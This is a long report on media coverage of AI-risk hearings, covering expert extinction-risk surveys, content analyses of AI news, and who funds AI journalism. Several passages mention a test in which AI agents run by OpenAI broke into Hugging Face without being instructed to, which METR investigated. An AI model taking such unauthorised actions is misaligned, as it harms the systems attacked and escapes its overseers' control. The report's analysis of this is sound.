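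In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner reported this in two sentences, directly after the 10 to 20 per cent figure. It was short enough to include in Sanders's speech too.

### One witness becomes two

Two days after the panel, Citizen Portal, whose software writes reports of public meetings, posted *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026). According to the article, a "Doctor Zhang" in Beijing warned that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and a "Doctor Tsai" then "twice affirmed the core concern".

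The two experts who seemed to agree were both Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The corrected transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Sanders restated Zeng's point and asked if that was correct, and Zeng agreed. Xue Lan, the other Chinese speaker, had not yet spoken. The confusion could have started with a misspelt name, since FindTube's captions spell Zeng's name "Zang" and at one point call him "Dr. thing".

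The article also cut off Tegmark's quotation before the condition about unregulated AI, though its headline includes the word "unregulated". *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), a second Citizen Portal article about the same session, kept the condition and noted that the transcript used two names for one witness. But it reported that members of the Senate's health and education committee had questioned the experts.

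Tsinghua's I-AIIG (2026), the institute that Xue leads, describes the session as a public meeting that Sanders convened and chaired. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) calls it a panel and names all four speakers correctly. No committee held the session, which matters for judging what experts think because Sanders did not have to negotiate the list of speakers with the other party and was free to invite four people who shared his concern.

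Human writers make similar mistakes. Pekingnology dated the panel to a Friday, though it took place on Wednesday evening in Washington, which was Thursday morning in Beijing. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called Sanders's private briefing in September a hearing. Citizen Portal did tell readers of both articles to check the video.

### What happens when someone asks thousands of researchers

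Krueger also told the panel that, according to several surveys, most AI experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. That slightly overstates the findings of the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Most put the chance at 5 per cent or more, and between 38 and 51 per cent of all respondents, depending on the question, put it at 10 per cent or more.

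These answers are now three years old, and AI has changed greatly since then. Two newer surveys asked different questions. The study of 272 experts, from June 2026, found that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but it defined catastrophe much more loosely. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is the newest result, but views on policy don't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 2 per cent risk or oppose one despite a 20 per cent risk.

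The older surveys are most useful as evidence about question wording. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

- Asked about AI causing this at any time, the median researcher, the one in the middle, said 5 per cent.
- Asked about the next 100 years, the median was also 5 per cent.
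- Asked about people's inability to control AI causing it, the median was 10 per cent.

The last answer is inconsistent with the first. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps people found extinction easier to imagine when the question included a way it could happen.

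The average also depends on how it is calculated. For the first version, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. A reporter could accurately use either figure in a headline.

In another study described by AI Impacts, researchers mentioned some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts says it knows of only one such result, and doubts that people who answer 5 per cent really mean a tiny risk.

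Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version of the first question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. The average answer was 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about extinction than most.

Only 15 per cent of the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, which raised a similar suspicion that worried researchers had skewed the result by volunteering in large numbers. There is good evidence against this. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5 per cent.

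Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. Asking for the probability of extinction does suggest that extinction is a serious possibility. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents were thinking of outcomes other than extinction, so calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* described it that way, telling readers there was a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction "according to over 1,500" researchers.

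A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting an answer. Only about 3 per cent named existential risks. In its article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded, "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the researchers could name only their greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction some day may still worry more about the disinformation already online. Tech Brew (2025) also warned its readers that the survey dates from the summer of 2024, before several major advances in AI.

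Earlier estimates were no higher. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median researcher gave extinction a 5 per cent chance in a 2016 survey and a 2 per cent chance in a 2019 survey.

### Is quoting both sides a false balance?

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence behind them is unequal. The best-known example comes from a 2004 study by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff of how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53 per cent of the 636 articles they examined gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, although climate scientists had largely settled on the first view. The reporters were following the usual rule of quoting both sides, but their coverage as a whole made broad agreement among scientists look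 like an even split.

Some people who worry about AI see the same problem when a reporter follows a warning with a sceptic. The comparison is weak for extinction, because the Boykoffs could measure newspapers against a scientific consensus. Climate scientists had temperature records and were explaining something already under way, whereas AI researchers are guessing about the future and disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives estimates ranging from less than 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told his interviewer that pretty much all the experts could agree on a figure below 99 per cent, but Yampolskiy's estimate is higher.

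A reporter who quotes both LeCun and Hinton isn't misrepresenting a consensus, but the two quotations suggest two camps, one sure of disaster and the other sure of safety. The typical researcher in 2023, though, thought disaster unlikely but possible. Giving the median and spread of researchers' estimates would be more accurate than quoting a second person.

The climate comparison does apply to narrower claims. METR's investigators had OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reporter does not need to find someone who doubts that it happened. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the attack, found that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner reported. An article in early 2026 that gave both sides of this question equal weight would have exaggerated the danger.

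### A fringe fear or a common one?

Critics such as Shendruk think reporters present a fringe fear as expert opinion. Shendruk argues that when a famous researcher gives a p(doom), the researcher's reputation takes the place of evidence. Zeteo's full headline was "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". Quoting nine experts who agree with a warning doesn't show how many of their colleagues do, and the UCL survey suggests that most researchers are focused on other things.

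Others think that reports treat a common concern as the obsession of one group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses that the insiders who spoke out in September were "not outside critics". Pekingnology recounts that after Sanders's panel, Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Readers could not learn from those lines whether other scientists shared the panel's fears.

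Professors can also seem less worried than they are. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains that academics became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when their field was known for promising too much. When asked, some say that AI will surely surpass people at every intellectual task soon enough, but they otherwise live as before. A reporter seeking an academic view may therefore mistake this caution for disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that the experts who know least about AI safety research are the least concerned. Reading it might make them worry more, or they might not have read it because they weren't worried.

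Each side is right about a different claim. Most researchers in the 2023 survey thought the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 5 per cent, so it is wrong to call that concern fringe. But there is hardly any evidence that most of them expect AI to kill everyone, let alone by 2030. The employees' statement isn't evidence of that either, because it gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could have signed it.

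## Whose voices and which risks does AI news carry?

About one in 14 news articles that report some harm from AI mentions a threat to humanity's existence, according to a content analysis covering 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. In a content analysis, researchers sort texts by fixed rules and count their features. Tracing the coverage of one hearing shows how particular reporters treated particular witnesses. Content analyses cover hundreds or thousands of articles, so they can show what readers usually get, although most of those articles probably have nothing to do with Congress.

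### The "industry-led" finding

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford University. Most of the articles started from an industry concern, and industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Academics made up about 17 per cent of the sources, according to the institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. Only 4 per cent of the articles cited anyone from civil society, which includes charities and campaign groups, and a later German study found the same share, according to *Ever heard of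 ethical AI?* (2022).

These percentages measure what prompted a story and who spoke in it, not whether it was favourable. An article about a new face-recognition product, for example, could be mostly about wrongful arrests. Brennen and Nielsen separately judged that reporters frequently amplified companies' self-interested claims. Both findings describe Britain four years before ChatGPT, but the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* still cites the 60 per cent figure to support the view that AI news is industry-led and "generally positive, even uncritical".

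More recent American evidence also shows a large share of industry sources. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) classified the people in New York Times articles from January to March 2024 by where they worked. People in commercial technology made up 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned, while people from civil society made up 3.5 per cent of those mentioned. Barakat, who works for a firm concerned with the politics of technology, does not give the number of articles or explain how the sample was chosen, so the percentages could rest on a few dozen stories or several hundred.

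Barakat also looked at how the newspaper introduced people. Those who commented on what a technology could do were usually industry insiders, and the Times called them "experts". It called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". In Barakat's view, the word "outside" suggests that real expertise is found inside companies. Readers could equally take it to mean that the professor had no stake in the product, which many would count in the professor's favor. A second example is harder to excuse. An article on anti-China feeling in Washington reported a warning that talk of competition could hurt efforts to regulate AI, but attributed it only to "civil society groups and academics". Without names, readers could not judge how much the critics knew.

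Some majority for industry is to be expected, because a story about a company's product has to quote the company. For a rough comparison, 11 of the 21 witnesses (52 per cent) at the hearings Leach studied had an industry label, so a reporter who quoted every witness equally would have given industry a smaller share than the 67 per cent it had in the Times that winter.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), a study in Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly, examined whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal quoted about AI, which effects they discussed, and where they placed responsibility for ethical problems. Reporters discussed effects on society and the economy most often, and they placed responsibility at the level of society more often than with individuals. Hearings suit that kind of story because senators argue about what companies and governments should do, and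 rarely about how one person should use a chatbot.

Counting sources by sector can hide how few people are behind a category. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 Swedish articles on AI by who wrote them. Academics wrote 31 of them. None of the articles by politicians or representatives of nongovernmental organisations discussed long-term risk. The articles that discussed it came most often from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy, and the same mathematician wrote all four of the articles from mathematics.

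### Tone, and who was in the story

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted sources and also tested whether they were associated with a particular tone. They studied 208 articles that had AI as a central topic, published between July 2021 and June 2022: 100 from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether benefits or costs dominated, and a check showed that they generally agreed.

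Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. That lead came entirely from the Journal, where benefits dominated in 58 articles and costs in 27. In the other two newspapers together, costs dominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37.

The difference between articles with different sources was much larger. Among the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion (including university researchers who had built it), 71 per cent were mainly about benefits. The share was 46 per cent among articles that cited both invested people and others, and 12 per cent among those that cited no invested party.

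The choice of story probably explains part of the gap. A reporter writing a cheerful product feature has little reason to call a critic, and one investigating a harm may find that the company won't comment. Calling a critic therefore might not make a given story more sceptical. In 21 per cent of the articles that cited only invested parties, drawbacks still dominated because the journalists added their own objections. This was most common at the Times (38 per cent of such articles) and rare at the Journal (7 per cent).

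Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight were mainly about costs. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 articles, 56 per cent of which were mainly about costs. Politicians or government officials appeared in 35, and 63 per cent of those were mainly about costs. These 35 articles are the closest any of the studies comes to coverage of Congress, and they suggest that stories with politicians in them were already more likely than average to focus on costs before the 2023 hearings.

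Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they define as grandiose promises together with a rise in coverage. Most articles contained no grandiose promises, and statements that AI had disappointed people were more common than such promises. The promises that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work very well. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

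So the cautious tone of 2021 mostly reflected doubts about whether AI worked. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell worry instead that AI will work extremely well while pursuing the wrong goal. A reader of those 208 articles would have learned to discount companies' promises, and might have discounted a warning about superhuman machines for the same reason.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters published between January 2022 and September 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the moral of each story, reduce it to keywords and rate the tone. About 33 per cent of the AI articles in the North American outlets (the Times, the Journal, the Post and Canada's Globe and Mail) were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per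 cent in outlets from China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American stories were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation.

Piper and Pearman think this has more to do with North American newspapers than with AI. They ran the same analysis on 4,000 articles that contained the search term but were not mainly about AI, and about 41 per cent of the North American ones were negative. By that measure, coverage of AI is slightly less negative than coverage of other subjects. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once they allowed for tone.

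Both results are open to doubt. In their published prompts, Piper and Pearman ask how a story represents AI. If the models received the same prompts for the comparison articles, the 41 per cent may reflect passing remarks about AI rather than the newspapers' general gloom. Allowing for tone is also partly circular, because warning of danger makes an article negative. The list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "fairness" and "responsibility", so a story praising a company for its responsible approach could count as cautionary.

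### Where existential risk ranks

The one-in-14 figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles with AI-related keywords and collected the full text of 42,853 of them. They then used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 that reported at least one harm, summarise each harm and assign it to a category. An article could fall into several categories.

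| Category | Examples | 27 countries | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election deception | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 6.7% |
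| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% | not reported |

Existential risk came fifth of the six. The percentages are shares of articles that reported a harm. The roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk make up less than 3 per cent of everything the researchers collected. This count gives little support to critics who complained in 2023 that talk of the far future was crowding out present harms. However, it treats a passing mention and a front-page warning as equal, so it doesn't measure how prominent those articles were.

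Existential risk's exact rank is less certain than the table suggests. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 across the categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and put about 15 per cent of the harms into a category that was plainly wrong. Errors of that size could easily reverse the gap of about one percentage point between existential risk and content safety, but they could not plausibly close the gap of more than 40 points between existential risk and societal risks. The researchers also started with 12 categories and dropped the six that GPT-4o was worst at recognising, so existential risk might rank lower in the full list.

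The categories also separate warnings that witnesses gave at the same hearing. Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons would fall under content safety, which includes chatbots that explain how to make them, while Russell's warning about control would count as existential. An article that covered only Amodei would therefore not have counted as existential, even with a headline about extinction, unless its text also mentioned extinction.

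*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), their second study, used the same database and months for six countries, but sorted the harms into seven categories from a list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against 300 harms sorted by hand. Among American articles that reported a harm, 37.3 per cent mentioned social, economic or environmental damage, 31.1 per cent mentioned deliberate misuse, and 20.0 per cent mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The last figure is about three times existential risk's share in North America in the first study.

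The first study did not necessarily miss two-thirds of the articles about extinction, because the MIT category combines AI that might escape human control with AI that performs badly. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with crude guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and the end of humanity. The first study also found that right-leaning outlets around the world mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8 per cent.

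In other categories, left- and right-leaning American outlets disagreed even more sharply about what the risk was. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning articles were often about AI that was biased against conservatives, or that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning ones covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false face match. The higher percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the right cares more about algorithmic bias. Coverage of misuse was similarly divided, with each side accusing the other of using AI to spread propaganda. Very few articles mentioned help with biological weapons, which had been Amodei's main subject.

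### When the model is the subject of the sentence

The grammar of a news story can also shape how readers think about risk. "The model broke in" and "OpenAI ran a test that led to a break-in" can describe the same event, but only the second mentions the company responsible.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) measured how common the first kind of sentence is. Of 18,032 English-language articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America, 1,631 were mainly about language models. In these, grammar-analysis software found 2,188 sentences with a model as the subject, which coders then read. The model appeared as something that acts in 742 of the articles (45.5 per cent). Only 144 (8.8 per cent) used words for mental activity, such as "thinks", and the coders found no descriptions of feelings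 or experiences.

The use of mental words varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP used them more than their share of the sample would predict. Some writers used such words as shorthand, and others used them to attack the technology, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6 per cent of the sentences explicitly denied that the model was acting on its own.

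Occasionally the grammar leads to a factual mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* traces how Reuters reported a "statement" about lapses in the safeguards of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement, an apology, came from a post that Grok itself had generated. xAI's press office had replied to Reuters only with "legacy media lies". Other outlets adapted the wire story before Reuters amended it, and a line in The Guardian attributed the promise of improvements to xAI. NBC News had earlier used the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objects that such wording spares Musk questions about how the company builds and tests its product.

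Moody objected to "rogue" on similar grounds, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to set a simple rule, because the agents acted without anyone telling them to. "Agents attacked Hugging Face" is therefore accurate in a way that "Grok apologised" is not, and is misleading only if the report leaves out OpenAI's part in the incident.

Professionals also disagree about this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It identifies three recurring debates: how developers should make AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. A reporter who chooses a verb for an AI agent takes a small position in the second debate, probably without meaning to.

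### Why the findings seem to conflict

The headline findings of these studies are that industry dominates AI news, that the news is cautious, that it is more positive than negative, and that it seldom mentions extinction. These findings can all be true because each percentage is a share of something different.

| Study | Articles from | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | 2018 | nearly 60% about industry news | British articles on AI |
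| Barakat | early 2024 | 67% from commercial technology | people quoted in one newspaper |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–22 | 46% mainly about benefits | articles in three US newspapers |
| Piper and Pearman | 2022–24 | 33% negative | North American articles on AI |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022–24 | 7% existential risk | articles that report a harm |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 2022–24 | 20% safety, failures and limits | US articles that report a harm |
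| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 2022–24 | 9% use mental words | articles mainly about language models |

There is good evidence that industry supplies many of the sources, but much weaker evidence that it therefore gets the coverage it wants. The Times and the Post were more critical than favourable even in the year before ChatGPT, when companies were the most common source. A company source is also no longer a reliable sign of an optimistic story, since Altman and Amodei gave reporters some of the most alarming quotations of 2023. A study that counts each of them as an industry voice would record those stories as evidence of industry's influence. That may be right if the warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, but researchers can't determine this by counting sources' job titles.

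The period a study covers matters because the release of ChatGPT changed what there was to report. Vicsek and colleagues note that studies of the following months disagree, with some finding more emphasis on risk and one finding that positive coverage still dominated. Many of these studies analysed only headlines or parts of articles, and a headline is often more dramatic than its article.

The choice of outlets may matter most. The studies of tone and quoted sources in the United States rely on The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all of which charge readers. The two studies of risk could collect only articles that were free to read, so they mostly leave such newspapers out. It is therefore not safe to combine the two groups of studies and conclude, for example, that the Times neglects existential risk because it quotes mainly industry.

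### The study nobody has done

None of these samples isolates coverage of congressional hearings. The two counts of risks also stop in October 2024, before Altman's second Senate appearance and almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Existential risk may well take up more of the news now.

A study of hearing coverage would need to start with a complete list of AI hearings since 2023, including those that no newspaper reported. If researchers chose hearings because they had made headlines, coverage would look more dramatic than it is. For each hearing, coders would list every claim about risk in the written testimony and transcript, along with any likelihood, date, condition, evidence or remedy the witness gave. The six hearings that Leach studied would make a manageable trial. If each of the 21 witnesses made about 30 claims, coders would have about 630 to follow.

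They would then collect everything published about each hearing, from the previews to the follow-ups a week or two later, and mark which claims appeared and which parts of each claim were kept. They could get subscription newspapers from commercial databases, as Piper and Pearman, and Vicsek and colleagues, did. If 200 websites carry the same Associated Press text, the researchers should count it both as one story and as 200, because it is one piece of reporting but may reach more readers than all the other coverage combined.

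The most useful result would be a comparison of the risk claims made at a hearing with those in the news reports about it. If loss of control made up 20 per cent of the claims at the hearing and 7 per cent of those in the reports, reporters would have cut its share by about two-thirds. If it made up 7 per cent of both, they would have reported it in proportion, and anyone who wanted more of it in the news would need to persuade the committee to choose different witnesses. Existing studies give only the share in the news, so they can't show which of these happened.

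With enough claims, researchers could also test why reporters pick up some and not others. If indexing is right, reporters will prefer a claim that a senator has repeated. If coverage is industry-led, they should report a claim more often when it comes from an executive than when a professor makes the same one. In July 2023, Amodei was an executive, a senator repeated his claim, and the claim included a date, so researchers can't tell from that hearing alone which of these mattered. Dozens of hearings could help separate them, because some professors will have given dates and senators will have ignored some executives.

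A second comparison, with other AI stories from the same outlets and weeks, would show whether hearings bring in people whom other AI news leaves out. Language models could do most of the matching, and current ones are far better than GPT-4o. People would still need to check a sample by hand, especially the conditions witnesses attach to their claims, because a model that misses an "if" in the testimony can't detect that a reporter left it out.

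## Who pays for reporting on AI, and does it matter?

Researchers who count the sources in AI news don't usually check who paid the reporter. Since 2022, donors concerned about AI safety have given about $26 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms and pays them to cover AI. OpenAI has given American newsrooms about $25 million in cash. Critics accuse both the donors and OpenAI of trying to influence the news, but nobody has shown that either's money changed what a reporter wrote about AI.

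### The Tarbell Center

Tarbell's main programme is a one-year fellowship. Fellows train for three months and then work as reporters for nine, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. They earn between $75,000 and $120,000, or up to $135,000 if they are senior. Time, Bloomberg, NBC News and CBS News have all hosted fellows. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

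Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 11 funders. The four largest are:

- Coefficient Giving, $23.1 million (89 per cent of the total)
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, $2.1 million
- the EA Infrastructure Fund, $593,334
- the Future of Life Institute, $150,000

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. It has long supported effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many effective altruists fear that AI could destroy humanity.

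Marius Hobbhahn, who testified to Congress at Josh Hawley's hearing in September 2026, had earlier directed $10,000 to Tarbell. He explained on Manifund that its journalists often asked better questions than their senior colleagues, had read the research and made fewer factual errors. He added that he did not mean they agreed with him. A donor's praise is weak evidence, but someone could check the claim about errors.

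Tarbell says it has a firewall between its donors and its own work, and another between itself and the newsrooms it supports. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises a Semafor report, Tarbell names anyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

That $10 million programme, announced by Tarbell in October 2026, funds whole newsrooms and series. The first grants were $250,000 for a team at the public broadcaster NPR that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, while Tarbell's earlier reporting grants were at most $20,000. Newton had already worked with Tarbell through the newsletter Platformer, and Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not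 interfered in editorial decisions.

Tarbell can still choose which subjects to pay for under the firewalls. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists Tarbell's priorities, including holding the leading AI companies to account and covering lobbying, AI policy, incidents, jobs and China. They also include AI's "transformative potential", so they aren't limited to dangers. Even so, a newsroom that could not otherwise afford an AI reporter will probably publish more about AI once someone pays for one.

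Tarbell is open about hoping to affect public debate. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruiting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it told candidates that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. It did not name the proposals. Many editors also hope their reporting will lead to new laws, but few recruit on a forum where so many readers already share a view about AI.

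### OpenAI's gifts, contracts and lawsuits

The $25 million figure for OpenAI comes from *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. His total leaves out some large one-off gifts. Much of the money has gone through two nonprofits that support local news, the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project. Tofel discloses that both occasionally hire him as a consultant.

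| Gift | Cash | Credits for AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 (shared with Microsoft) | $5 million | $5 million |
| American Journalism Project, July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lenfest Institute, September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |

Most of this money pays for software and the people who build it, not for reporters who cover AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* reported that each of the first five newsrooms received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer planned a search tool for its archives, and The Seattle Times wanted help selling advertising. Tarbell's money is therefore much more directly connected to coverage of congressional testimony, although the two totals are almost equal.

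OpenAI pays for some reporting. In January 2025 it agreed to fund four new local newsrooms for Axios, whose chief executive had complained the year before about companies "begging OpenAI and Google for money", according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). The arrangement has since grown, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* describes a Colorado reporter who covers two counties with ChatGPT's help.

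Tom Rubin, who manages OpenAI's relations with publishers, says in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that such partnerships show "that the technology can benefit society". Tofel thinks they are a form of marketing that may also soften support for regulation and taxes. He would let newsrooms take the money, but wants them to tell readers where it originally came from, instead of naming only the nonprofit that passed it on, and to spend a comparable amount on investigating AI companies. He trusts editors to stay independent, but says that larger gifts make it more tempting "not to bite the hand" that offers them.

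There is some evidence that newsrooms still report critically on AI companies despite the funding. Axios broke the news of Hawley's investigation into OpenAI and reported METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face in some detail. Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the Lenfest programme while at ProPublica, wrote that he never felt he had to be less careful about AI (Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*). But as a technology director, he was less likely to feel pressure than an editor with a damaging story about OpenAI. And a few critical articles can't show whether there would have been more without the money.

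Other publishers have contracts with OpenAI, many of which license their articles to the company in return for payment. Nieman Lab reported that by January 2025 OpenAI had ties of some kind with 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press. The Associated Press wrote the most widely reprinted stories about Sam Altman's 2023 testimony, so if a contract did affect its coverage, readers of many newspapers would see the result.

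The New York Times has the opposite interest. It sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023 and might gain if the public came to distrust the company. In July 2026 it joined the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations in accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), whose own newsroom has OpenAI money through Lenfest. OpenAI disputes the Times's case, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* notes that a court dismissed some more of the claims in August. Even after the Times sued, most of the people its reporters quoted on AI in early 2024 still came from the industry.

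### The NBC story

The argument over funding became public in autumn 2025. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported on 15 October that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas from the company as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas too broad and a form of intimidation. In one, OpenAI asked Encode, a group that had helped draft California's AI safety law, about its funders and any contact with Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, denied trying to intimidate anyone and said the subpoenas were about preserving evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

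OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a Semafor report, revealed the complaint on 7 December. OpenAI had pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story, also gave money to Tarbell. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the reporter's funding, and NBC should have disclosed it when it published the story. But according to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting. The disclosure gave readers a reason to check the story more carefully, but not to think it was false.

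Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that Tarbell exists to support rigorous, independent journalism that holds powerful people to account, and that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write. He said fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy", and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its factual findings. He added that journalists should investigate AI companies, including OpenAI, because they are becoming some of the most powerful organisations in the world, and that Tarbell was proud to support that work.

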